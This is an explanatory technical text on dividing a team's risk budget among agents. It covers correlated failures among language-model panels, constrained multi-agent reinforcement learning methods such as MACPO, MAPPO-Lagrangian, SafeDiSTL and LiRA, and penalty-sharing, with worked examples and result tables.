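If the results are independent, their variances add, so the team's total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$. The amount that the team will miss with probability $\Delta$ is therefore

$$\sum_i \mu_i - z(\Delta)\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2} .$$

Setting the two amounts equal gives $z(\delta) = C\,z(\Delta)$, or

$$\delta_i = \Phi\big(C\,\Phi^{-1}(\Delta)\big), \qquad C = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}{\sum_i \sigma_i} .$$

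Many combinations of shares would work, and Ponda and colleagues give all agents the same share. For $N$ identical agents, $C = 1/\sqrt{N}$. With four agents and a team limit of 5%, each may run a risk of about 20.5%, so the shares add up to 82%.

For example, suppose each of the four drones surveys 100 square kilometres on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

| Share for each drone | Total the team can promise | Real chance of missing it |
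|---|---|---|
| 1.25% (union bound) | 310 km² | 0.0004% |
| 5% (the team's limit, unadjusted) | 334 km² | 0.05% |
| 20.5% (adjusted) | 367 km² | 5% |

With the adjusted shares, there is a 60% chance that at least one drone misses its own target. That is harmless here because another drone's surplus usually covers the shortfall, but using the same formula for crashes would be disastrous.

Ponda and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 6 aircraft and 60 urgent tasks of uncertain duration. Some aircraft were fast but unpredictable, and others were slower but more reliable. The aircraft divided the tasks by auction, and each one simulated many possible outcomes and bid the score it could reach at its permitted level of risk. For this mixed team, the researchers set $C = \sqrt{2/N}$, which would be exact if half the aircraft contributed all the uncertainty. With a team risk limit of 5%, this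 gives each aircraft a risk limit of about 17%.

Without the adjustment, the team was much more cautious than it needed to be. The adjustment brought the real risk closer to the limit and raised the guaranteed score to about that of a central planner that assigned tasks one at a time. The team's total score was nearly Gaussian, as the formula requires, even though the individual uncertainties were not. *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2013) improved on these results by using more detailed knowledge of how each agent's scores vary.

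The formula depends on independence in a way that the union bound does not. If a headwind slows every drone, the shortfalls no longer cancel. Let $r$ be the correlation between any two agents' results. For identical agents, the correct factor becomes

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}} .$$

When $r = 1$, the factor is 1 and each agent may use only 5%. If a planner wrongly assumes independence and gives four drones 20.5% each, it will miss its target 11.6% of the time when $r$ is 0.3 and 20.5% of the time when $r$ is 1. Larger teams are more sensitive to correlation. With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the real risk from 5% to 31%.

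The corrected factor equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n = N/(1+(N-1)r)$ is the number of independent agents that would have the same effect. $n$ stays below $1/r$ however large the team is.

### Do language models fail together?

Researchers have used the same quantity $n$ to measure how much a panel of language models gains from its size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one for independent judges. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained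 only a small part of the gap in accuracy between the panel and independent judges.

Bhardwaj and colleagues paired two copies of one model on retail and financial tasks. The copies failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions. If these failures were independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent received the first one's work, so the first agent's errors could have caused part of this excess. However, agents that worked in parallel and never saw each other's output also failed together far more often than they would by chance.

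Using different models helps only somewhat. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent with a model from another company, both agents still failed on 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they often chose the same wrong answer. They did so 60% of the time on one set of questions, where random choices would have matched 33% of the time, and 42% on another, where random choices would have matched 13% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may persist as AI improves.

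Choosing for diversity can also mean accepting a weaker model. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then both are wrong with probability

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are 10% and 5%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.5% when errors are independent, but it can be as high as 5% when errors are linked. In one test on 15 models, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation.

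Correlations between pairs of agents are also not enough to predict how often the whole team fails together. Suppose three agents each fail 10% of the time and any two fail together 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three could then fail together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, and newer models would solve some of them, but the gap matters because a risk budget based on pairwise correlations could underestimate how often all the agents fail together.

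For these reasons, voting among models often fails to beat the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read chemical hazard codes from official pages. The vote was wrong once in 90 runs, while the best model made no errors and the worst was wrong 30 times. A vote therefore protects an operator who doesn't know which model is best. But the software that counts the votes can fail too, and then it doesn't matter how many agents were right. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if this software failed 5% of the time, the team would lose most of its advantage over the middle-ranked model.

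Shared information can link agents' failures even when their models differ. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers that approves an action if at least two vote for it. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, the panel approved an unsafe action 97.3% of the time. Changing only the models lowered this to 96.8%, while giving the reviewers separate sources of evidence lowered it to 6.7%. The researchers programmed these links into the simulation, so the figures don't measure how often real reviewers would fail. They still show why an operator should check data sources as well as models.

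The union bound is useless for agents that fail this often, since four agents with a 25% risk each add up to 100%. To get a better guarantee, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of a model on the same 717 missions and recorded which ones failed together. All four succeeded on 53.3% of missions. Using only the results for single agents and pairs, they could guarantee that all four would succeed on at least 24.6% of missions. Adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%.

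They warn against filling the gaps with an assumed pattern of correlation, the kind of model that predicted too few shared failures in Chen's test. In one simulation, the assumed pattern was correct for every pair of agents but wrong overall. A lower bound on the success rate that should have been valid 95% of the time was valid in 36% of trials with 250 missions. With 2,000 missions it was valid in only 1%, because the extra data made the estimate more precise without correcting the assumption.

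## How do learning agents keep to a shared limit?

Planners and markets both need estimates of how each agent's actions affect its chance of failing. Agents that learn by reinforcement start without such estimates and improve by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The standard model of a team that learns under a safety limit is the constrained Markov game. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, build it from these parts:

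- a state $s$, such as the positions of all the robots in a warehouse, which changes at every step in response to what the agents do;
- a policy $\pi_i$ for each agent $i$, which gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent observes;
- a reward $r$ and a safety cost $c$ at every step, which depend on the state and on the joint action $a$ of all the agents;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less;
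- a cost budget $d$.

The agents look for a joint policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

One budget covers the whole team, as it also does in *SafeDiSTL* (2026), so nobody has to set shares before training.

### Learning with an adjustable penalty

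The usual way to train under such a limit is to subtract the cost from the reward with a weight $\lambda$, and to adjust the weight until the cost fits the budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe $\lambda$ as the price of violating the limit. It is the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, as $p$ was in the risk market. The method is called primal–dual because it alternates between the policies (the primal variables) and the multiplier (the dual variable):

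1. Run the current policies for a batch of episodes, and measure the average cost $\hat J_C$.
2. Improve each agent's policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward.
3. Update the weight to $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat J_C - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size. It rises when the team is over budget and falls when there is slack.
4. Repeat until the policies and $\lambda$ settle.

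Suppose two warehouse robots may cause 1.25 near misses per shift between them. Each picks a speed $v$ of up to 2 metres per second and causes $v^2$ near misses per shift on average. An extra metre per second is worth ten deliveries to robot A and five to robot B. The robots don't know these formulas, but suppose they practise long enough in each round to find the best speeds for the current $\lambda$, which are $5/\lambda$ and $2.5/\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.5$, training goes like this:

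| Round | $\lambda$ | A's speed | B's speed | Near misses | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 3.38 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 2.74 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 4.12 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 4.42 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 1.60 | 14.2 |
| End | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 12.5 |

Robot A ends up with 80% of the budget, although nobody chose that division. If each robot had been limited to half of it, they would have made 11.9 deliveries.

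The team stays over budget until the end. With a step size of 1, $\lambda$ would jump to 6.75 after the first round, near misses would drop to 0.69, and the robots would then approach the budget from below. That is safer but makes them slower than necessary for a while. Real learners improve their policies only a little between updates of $\lambda$, so the number of near misses changes late and $\lambda$ can overshoot in both directions.

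Once training ends, $\lambda$ usually has no further effect. If the warehouse floor later becomes slippery, the finished policies keep their old speeds, and nothing brings the cost back down to $d$.

### Teams for which no penalty works

For a single agent, under mild conditions, some value of $\lambda$ leads to the best policy within the limit. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that this can fail for agents that act independently. In their counterexample, two agents each choose between a cautious action and a bold one. The pair earns 3 if both are cautious, 2 if only one is bold, and 4 if both are bold. The cost is 1 when both are bold and 0 otherwise, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5.

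If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agents do best by always being bold, which takes them to twice the limit. If $\lambda$ is above 1, they do best by always being cautious, and they earn 3. Under the best independent policies within the limit, each agent is bold 71% of the time and they earn 3.09, but no value of $\lambda$ makes that the best choice. The primal–dual loop would keep switching between the two extremes, and an operator who stopped it at the wrong moment would deploy a pair of agents that breaks the limit.

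The agents could avoid the problem by sharing a coin toss. If both were bold on heads and cautious on tails, they would earn 3.5 at a cost of exactly 0.5. Two robots could use the same sequence of random numbers to do this without communicating during the task.

Alatur and colleagues propose a method that does not use $\lambda$ and starts from a safe team policy. In each round, every agent finds its best change that keeps the team within the limit while the others stay as they are, and only the agent with the largest gain makes its change. Every policy along the way is safe, but the team can get stuck. If both agents start cautious, neither gains by being bold alone, so they stay at 3. Learning safely in an unknown environment can also take a lot of data. The number of samples that guarantees success grows with the tenth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about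 a thousand.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) also keeps the team within its limit at every iteration, but lets the agents learn independently.

### From a cost budget to a failure probability

By the union bound, a cost budget can enforce a joint risk budget if the cost counts violations. If each violation costs 1, without discounting, $d = 0.01$ keeps the probability of any violation at or below 1%. Common design choices weaken this guarantee or remove it:

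- **Graded costs.** If a crash costs 1 and a light touch costs 0.1, a budget of 0.01 allows a light touch in 10% of episodes. In general, if the mildest violation costs $m$, the bound is $d/m$. If costs shrink gradually to zero, there is no bound.
- **Discounting.** With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 100 costs about 0.37 and one at step 500 costs 0.007. A budget of 0.01 then guarantees only about 2.7% for episodes of 100 steps, and nothing at all for episodes of 500.
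- **Averaging over agents.** Patel and Truong follow a benchmark convention that divides the team's cost by the number of agents. In a team of ten, one agent's violation then costs 0.1, and a budget of 0.01 allows one in 10% of episodes.

The budget can also be stricter than intended. If a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a forbidden zone and usually stays there for 50 steps, a budget of 0.01 limits the chance of entering to about 0.02%. An operator can make the expected cost equal the probability of any violation by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation in an episode and 0 to later ones, without discounting. The budget $d$ can then be set to $\Delta$.

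Small budgets are hard to train with because $\lambda$ depends on a measured violation rate, which is noisy when violations are rare. Suppose a team's true risk is exactly at its limit of 1% and each round has 100 episodes. In 37% of rounds the team has no violations, so $\lambda$ falls even though the team has no slack. In 26% it has two or more, so $\lambda$ rises. Larger batches reduce this noise, but a limit of one in a million would take millions of episodes per round.

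### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known methods for teams, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which researchers still use as baselines. In its setup, the agents share a reward, but each has its own costs and limits. Each cost depends on the state and on that agent's own action. Someone must therefore divide a joint budget before training starts, and the algorithms only help each agent stay within its share.

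The difficulty that MACPO addresses is that agents learn at the same time. Two robots might each learn that going through a doorway first saves time, on the assumption that the other will wait. If both change at once, they block each other. MACPO has the agents update one after another, in a random order:

1. The team runs its current policies and estimates how each action affects the team's reward and the agent's own cost.
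2. The first agent looks for a policy that earns more, subject to two conditions. The change must be small, and the agent's estimated cost must stay within its limit.
3. The next agent does the same, but calculates the reward as if the first agent had already switched to its new policy. It also keeps some of its cost limit in reserve, because the first agent's change may have raised its costs.
4. The remaining agents follow in turn, and the team then collects new data.

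The reserve comes from a bound on how much agent $i$'s expected cost $J_i$ can change:

$$J_i(\text{new}) \le J_i(\text{old}) + L_i + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{N} D_h , \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma A_i}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here $L_i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own change, $D_h$ measures how far agent $h$'s policy has moved (the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state), and $A_i$ is the most that one action can shift agent $i$'s expected cost. If every update satisfies this bound, the team's reward never falls and every agent stays within its limits throughout training.

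The bound is too strict to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_i = 1$, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If agent $i$ has room for one more unit of cost, all the agents' changes together can total only about 0.000025, which is enough for one agent to raise the probability of a choice from 50% to about 50.4%. The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average change over the states that the team visits, and estimates costs with a linear approximation. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting policy can break a limit. When that happens, the agent takes a step aimed only at reducing its cost.

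MAPPO-Lagrangian keeps the one-at-a-time updates but replaces the hard limit with an adjustable penalty for each agent. It is simpler to program and needs less computation. In the original tests, different agents controlled different joints of a simulated robot, which had to move without hitting obstacles. Both methods reduced unsafe behavior to almost zero, and MAPPO-Lagrangian usually earned more reward. Neither earned more than HAPPO, which has no safety limit. The agents started from unsafe policies, so these tests could not confirm the theoretical guarantee, which requires a safe start.

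### When does the limit apply?

A claim that a method "satisfies the constraint" may mean that the average cost is within budget after training, that it is within budget throughout training, or that no single episode goes over. Patel and Truong measure these separately. Their own method, Co2PO, lets agents post short warnings to one another when they predict danger. In tests where simulated robots had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, the average results were:

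| Method | Highest average cost at any checkpoint | Average cost after training | Best reward within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no limit) | 855 | 525 | 866 |
| MACPO | 79 | 6.9 | 738 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1.5 | 1,593 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 12.3 | 1,709 |

Co2PO earned about 7% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but its highest cost was over a hundred times as large. That may be a good trade in a simulator, where violations do no harm, but hardly on real machines. MAPPO-Lagrangian's soft penalty also did better than MACPO's hard limit on every measure, so MACPO's theoretical guarantee was a poor guide to which method would be safer. Patel and Truong say that no method met the budget by the end of training in a second group of tasks, where agents had to reach goals among hazards.

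These budgets are also far looser than a joint risk budget. The policies that Patel and Truong count as safe have average costs well above 1, so staying within the budget gives no useful bound on the chance that any violation occurs.

Safety during training matters most when agents learn on real equipment. Ten thousand practice episodes with a 1% risk each would produce about a hundred failures, even if the average stayed within its limit. A joint budget of 1% for the whole training period would allow a risk of about one in a million per episode.

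A limit that must hold in every episode is easiest to enforce when the agents can count what they have used. Vora, Shomorony and Ornik (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs*, train a system that schedules a fixed total number of repairs for up to 1,000 industrial robots. They divide the robots into groups, give each group repairs in proportion to its size, and show the policy how many repairs are left so that it can use them more sparingly as they run out. With 100 robots, the time until the first robot failed averaged 81 steps, compared with 38 when the groups were random. With 1,000 robots, the difference almost disappeared (35 steps against 33). A team could count near misses in the same way, but it can't count a probability of failure directly, so it would have to estimate the risk of each step and keep a running total.

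### Learning without a central trainer

MACPO and Co2PO rely on central training, which can use information from every agent. *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents Safe Dec-PG, a method with no central trainer. Each agent sees all states and actions, but its rewards, costs and limits are private. It also keeps a copy of the whole team's policy parameters. In every round, it averages its copy with its neighbours' copies, moves it in the direction that seems to help the team, and adjusts a penalty for its own limit.

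Lu and colleagues prove that the copies come to agree and that the method approaches a stationary point, where no small change would improve the penalised objective. This doesn't guarantee the best policy or protect the team during training. In a test where five agents had to reach landmarks without colliding, Safe Dec-PG kept them further apart than a method with no limits and earned a similar reward.

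In the published formulation of Safe Dec-PG, the agents agree on a list of everyone's parameters, and that list can give each agent a different policy. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) nevertheless objects that Safe Dec-PG assumes similar agents whose policies converge. The more serious drawback seems to be that every agent has to store and send the list, which grows with the team.

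Later methods reduced what each agent needs to know. *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (2023) has agents update their policies with information from nearby agents only. In *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), agents also stop sharing the penalty weights with the whole team, because these can reveal private information. They pass them only to immediate neighbours and estimate the rest. The method approaches a stationary point, with an error that shrinks as agents use information from further away. If each policy depends only on direct neighbours, the error is of order $\gamma^{\kappa+1}$, where $\kappa$ is the distance in links. With $\gamma = 0.9$, extending $\kappa$ from 1 to 20 reduces this factor from 0.81 to 0.11. With $\gamma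 = 0.99$, it falls only from 0.98 to 0.81, so tasks with a long horizon still need information from far away.

All of these decentralised methods give each agent its own limit. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) instead handles a limit on the team's total. Each agent learns a policy that takes $\lambda$ as an input, so it learns before the task how to act at any value of $\lambda$. The policy works like a stored demand curve in a risk market, with $\lambda$ as the price. During the task, the agents keep adjusting $\lambda$ and agree on its value by exchanging one number with their neighbours.

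The agents need to agree on $\lambda$. Suppose two buildings may use 10 units of power between them, and one needs 7 while the other needs 3. Under an equal split, the first is 2 over its share and the second is 2 under. If each building adjusted its own $\lambda$, the first would face a rising penalty even though the pair is within its limit. When they average their values, the two differences cancel. In simulations of an electricity grid, agents that didn't share $\lambda$ met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. Agents that did share it met both the limit and the demand, at a cost within 0.2% of a central planner's.

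The method scales to 1,000 agents, while Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list no more than 20 for earlier constrained methods. It does this by assuming that no agent's actions affect another's state, so it can't be used for robots that might collide. The limit also applies to a long-run average, so the total may exceed it for a while, which is acceptable for a power contract but not for a limit on crashes.

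### Safety in every state

Some recent methods replace the average with a rule that must hold at every step. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) observes that a safety violation can become unavoidable before it happens. A car that needs 10 metres to stop and is 8 metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. The team should therefore stay within the set of states from which it can remain safe indefinitely.

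Each agent learns a safety policy solely for avoiding violations and a task policy for earning reward. The states that the safety policies can keep safe form the known safe set, and the task policies may use only actions that keep the team inside it. Agents update one at a time, each taking the others' current policies into account. With six agents and ten actions each, they compare 60 options per state instead of a million joint actions.

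Li and Azizan prove that the process ends in a generalised Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own part while the team stays within the shared limit. This policy need not be the best available. In the example from Alatur and colleagues, two cautious agents are in such an equilibrium with a reward of 3, although 3.09 is possible.

The proof assumes exact calculations and a finite number of states and actions. For larger problems, Li and Azizan use neural networks and adjustable penalties, and they note that the strict guarantee no longer applies. In tests on three simulated robots, each controlled by two to four agents, this version earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations. Early in training, though, it broke the speed limit on one robot more often than MACPO did, because the agents learned to run fast before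 they learned to stay under the limit.

Two other methods also require safety at every step but divide the safety rule among the agents. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives agents local obligations that each cover only part of the team's situation. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), each agent has constraints it can check from its own observations.

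A rule with no exceptions corresponds to a joint risk budget of zero. Li and Azizan extend their theory to random disturbances by requiring safety under every possible outcome. If the disturbances are Gaussian, they can be any size, so an aircraft would not count as safe at any height. The method therefore suits teams whose disturbances have a known maximum.

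## Which agent should bear the penalty for a shared violation?

When a team learns under a shared limit, a violation produces a single cost for the whole team. The primal–dual loop multiplies that cost by $\lambda$ and usually subtracts the same penalty from every agent's reward, even for agents that could not have affected the violation. A training method can instead give each agent a responsibility share $\rho_i$, its fraction of the common penalty. It might penalize the agent whose actions most influenced the violation, or the agent that can change its behaviour most easily.

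The agent that can fix a violation fastest may not be the one that can fix it with the least loss to the team. *Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes two delivery robots approaching a narrow corridor, only one of them with an urgent package. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the robots will come 2 metres closer together than the safety rule allows. Robot A is fast and carries the package. Each second it waits adds 2 metres of clearance and loses the team 10 points. Robot B is slow and empty, and each second it waits adds half a metre and loses 1 point. A can solve the problem by waiting one second, which loses 10 points, or B can solve it by waiting four seconds, which loses 4.

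A has four times as much influence on the clearance, so a rule based on influence charges it 80% of the penalty. But B should be the one to wait, because it gives up 2 points per metre of clearance and A gives up 5. If each robot pays $2\lambda\rho_i$ per missing metre (so that equal shares give the usual penalty of $\lambda$), it starts to wait once $\lambda$ passes these values:

| Rule | A's share | B's share | A waits above | B waits above |
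|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| By influence | 80% | 20% | 3.1 | 5 |
| Mostly to the robot that adapts cheaply | 20% | 80% | 12.5 | 1.25 |

As $\lambda$ rises from zero, charging by influence makes A wait first, so the team loses 10 points when it could have lost only 4. Equal shares give the right result, as a single price did in the risk market, but only if $\lambda$ settles between 2 and 5. Above 5, both robots learn to wait. Charging B 80% of the penalty widens the safe range to between 1.25 and 12.5, which matters for learners whose $\lambda$ rarely rises smoothly.

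Influence still matters when the aim is to adapt with little loss. If B's waiting added only 0.1 metres per second, each metre gained would mean losing 10 points, and A should wait instead. If both robots lost the same number of points per second of delay, A would again be the right one to penalise. Influence is therefore a reasonable guide for teams whose members give up similar amounts when they adapt.

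### Charging by influence

*SafeDiSTL* was designed for cases such as three robots that push a package past an obstacle. If the package hits the obstacle and all three pay the same penalty, they may all learn to stop pushing, when one of them only needed to push sideways. The method works out who could have made a difference:

1. The designer writes the shared rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, such as "the package always stays clear of every obstacle". The margin of a run is its smallest clearance at any moment. If the margin is negative, its size is the depth of the worst violation.
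2. The team incurs a cost only when a violation becomes deeper than any before it in the same run. If the package goes 2 cm into the forbidden zone, retreats to 1 cm and then goes 5 cm in, the costs are 2, 0 and 3. They add up to the worst depth.
3. For each agent $i$ and time step $t$, the method calculates how strongly a small change in the action $a_{i,t}$ would have changed the margin. This sensitivity, $z_{i,t}$, is the size of the margin's derivative with respect to the action. It comes from differentiating through a simulation of the whole run, so it includes delayed effects.
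4. The weights $w_{i,t} = z_{i,t} / \sum_j z_{j,t}$ divide the cost at each time step.
5. If the team's cost at that step is $\Delta c_t$, agent $i$ pays $N\,\Delta c_t\, w_{i,t}$.
6. Each agent learns from its own charges, while $\lambda$ responds to the undivided cost.

Suppose the three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 when the violation deepens by 3 cm. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their penalties are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9. The average penalty is still 3, so the division doesn't loosen the team's limit.

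The derivative in step 3 uses a smoothed version of the margin. The exact margin depends only on the worst moment, so its derivative may not reflect another moment that was almost as bad.

The method uses the size of the derivative but ignores its direction, so a robot pulling the package away from the obstacle can receive as large a penalty as one pushing it towards the obstacle. The shares also depend on how the designer expresses the actions, because rescaling one robot's controls changes its sensitivity without changing its behaviour. The shares add up to the total penalty, but training on them does not generally follow the true gradient of that total, as the paper acknowledges.

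In the transport test, "safe delivery" means the package reached its goal and kept the required clearance throughout. The figures are averages over six training runs, with 500 test episodes per run for each number of obstacles. MAPPO-Lagrangian was the best of the earlier methods with a safety limit.

| Obstacles | Safe delivery, SafeDiSTL | Safe delivery, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Clearance kept, SafeDiSTL | Clearance kept, MAPPO-Lagrangian |
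|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 82.0% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 55.4% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 17.4% | 21.2% |

MACPO never delivered the package. With one obstacle, a learner with no safety limit delivered it safely 8.8% of the time, slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the earlier methods are weak baselines.

The best evidence for dividing the penalty comes from a version that kept the same penalty but applied it equally to all three robots. With one obstacle, the robots kept the required clearance in about 75% of runs but delivered the package safely in at most 5.6%. They had mostly learned to protect the package by not delivering it, which is the deadlock the method was meant to prevent.

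Even so, the team broke the rule in 18% of runs in the easiest setting. With three obstacles it did so in 83%, more often than with MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both rates are far above a joint risk budget of 1%. The cost budget here also limits the average depth of the worst violation, so it doesn't limit how often shallow ones happen.

In a navigation test, four agents had to pass through gaps in two barriers without losing radio contact. They arrived safely in 43.9% of runs, compared with 32.8% with MAPPO-Lagrangian. They kept contact slightly less often than with MAPPO-Lagrangian (54.7% against 56.6%) but reached the goal much more often. With equal charges and the same cost, only 2.6% of runs were safe and successful.

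The traffic test gives less support for penalising agents by influence. Six districts controlled how many cars they let into a shared city centre, which had a limit on congestion. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips as a learner with no limit, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 47.6% and 42.5%. All three almost eliminated time above the limit. But penalising the districts equally, and still only when a violation was getting worse, completed 78.6% as many trips and kept congestion nearly as low. Most of the gain over the earlier methods therefore seems to have come from how the violation was measured. Perhaps the six districts' roles were too similar for distinguishing between them to help much.

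The method also needs a differentiable simulator, which is hard to build for tasks with a lot of physical contact. The paper suggests estimating the derivatives by changing each action slightly and running the simulation again. Each transport run, with three robots, two force components per robot and 500 time steps, would need about 3,000 extra simulations.

### Charging whoever can adapt most cheaply

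Cao and colleagues learn the shares instead of calculating them from influence. In their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), agent $i$ trains on the reward

$$r_i - N\lambda\rho_i c, \qquad \rho_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \rho_i = 1 ,$$

where $c$ is the shared cost and $\lambda$ adjusts as usual. The shares determine only how strongly each agent feels the penalty, and LiRA adjusts them to raise welfare, which is the (possibly weighted) sum of the agents' original rewards.

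The theory behind this concerns generalised Nash equilibria, the stable joint policies that Li and Azizan's method also reaches. There may be many of them. Cao and colleagues prove that each set of positive shares selects exactly one, and that changing the shares moves the team smoothly to another. Any limit that was binding remains exactly at its budget, but welfare may rise or fall. The proof requires that:

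- the rewards and costs are smooth functions of the agents' policies;
- each agent's reward is concave in its own policy, and each shared cost is convex in the joint policy;
- some joint policy stays strictly inside every limit;
- the reward gradients, weighted by the shares, are strongly monotone, which roughly means that agents respond more to their own choices than to one another's;
- the same limits stay binding as the shares change, each with a positive multiplier, and none of them duplicates another.

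In a small game from the paper, two agents each want 3 units of a resource but may use only 4 in total. Each loses half the square of the amount it gives up. At equilibrium, an agent with share $\rho_i$ of the penalty uses $3 - 2\rho_i$ units, so the total is 4 however the penalty is divided. If agent 1's losses count three times as much as agent 2's, equal shares give a weighted loss of 2.0, while giving agent 1 25% and agent 2 75% reduces it to 1.5. In general, the best shares in this game are inversely proportional to the weights.

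If the two agents count equally, equal shares are best. Under the theorem's conditions, equal shares are also best whenever welfare is the plain sum of rewards and no agent's actions affect another's reward, because the conditions for equilibrium and maximum welfare are then the same. At equilibrium, unequal shares can therefore help only if some agents count for more or if agents affect one another's rewards. In a second game in the paper, agents do affect one another's rewards. That game has two limits, and the best shares are 75% and 25% for one limit and 25% and 75% for the other.

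Agents in training have not reached equilibrium, so LiRA tests its shares on copies of them:

1. It makes $M$ copies of the current learners and trains each for $q$ updates.
2. It measures the welfare that the copies achieve and estimates how welfare would respond to a change in the shares.
3. It adjusts the shares, discards the copies and trains the real agents for a while.

The estimate in step 2 has to account for how a change in the shares affects both what the agents learn from a given batch of experience and what experience they collect next. A trial needs at least two updates to capture both effects. In the main building test, LiRA used eight copies with two updates each, so it collected 16 trial batches, which fixed shares don't require, for every 10 batches of real training.

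Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. Every agent had equal weight in all four tasks.

| Task | Welfare, equal shares | Welfare, separate multipliers | Welfare, LiRA | Shared cost, LiRA | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for 3 buildings | −16,870 | −16,870 | −14,510 | 28.73 kWh | 28.76 kWh |
| Inventory for 400 products | −596.3 million | −597.3 million | −591.4 million | 21.30 million; 28,680 | 20.35 million; 32,690 |
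| Harvesting by 7 agents | 42.7 | 44.7 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 68 |
| Driving, 4 cars | 49.7 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 0.89 incidents per 1,000 steps | 1 |

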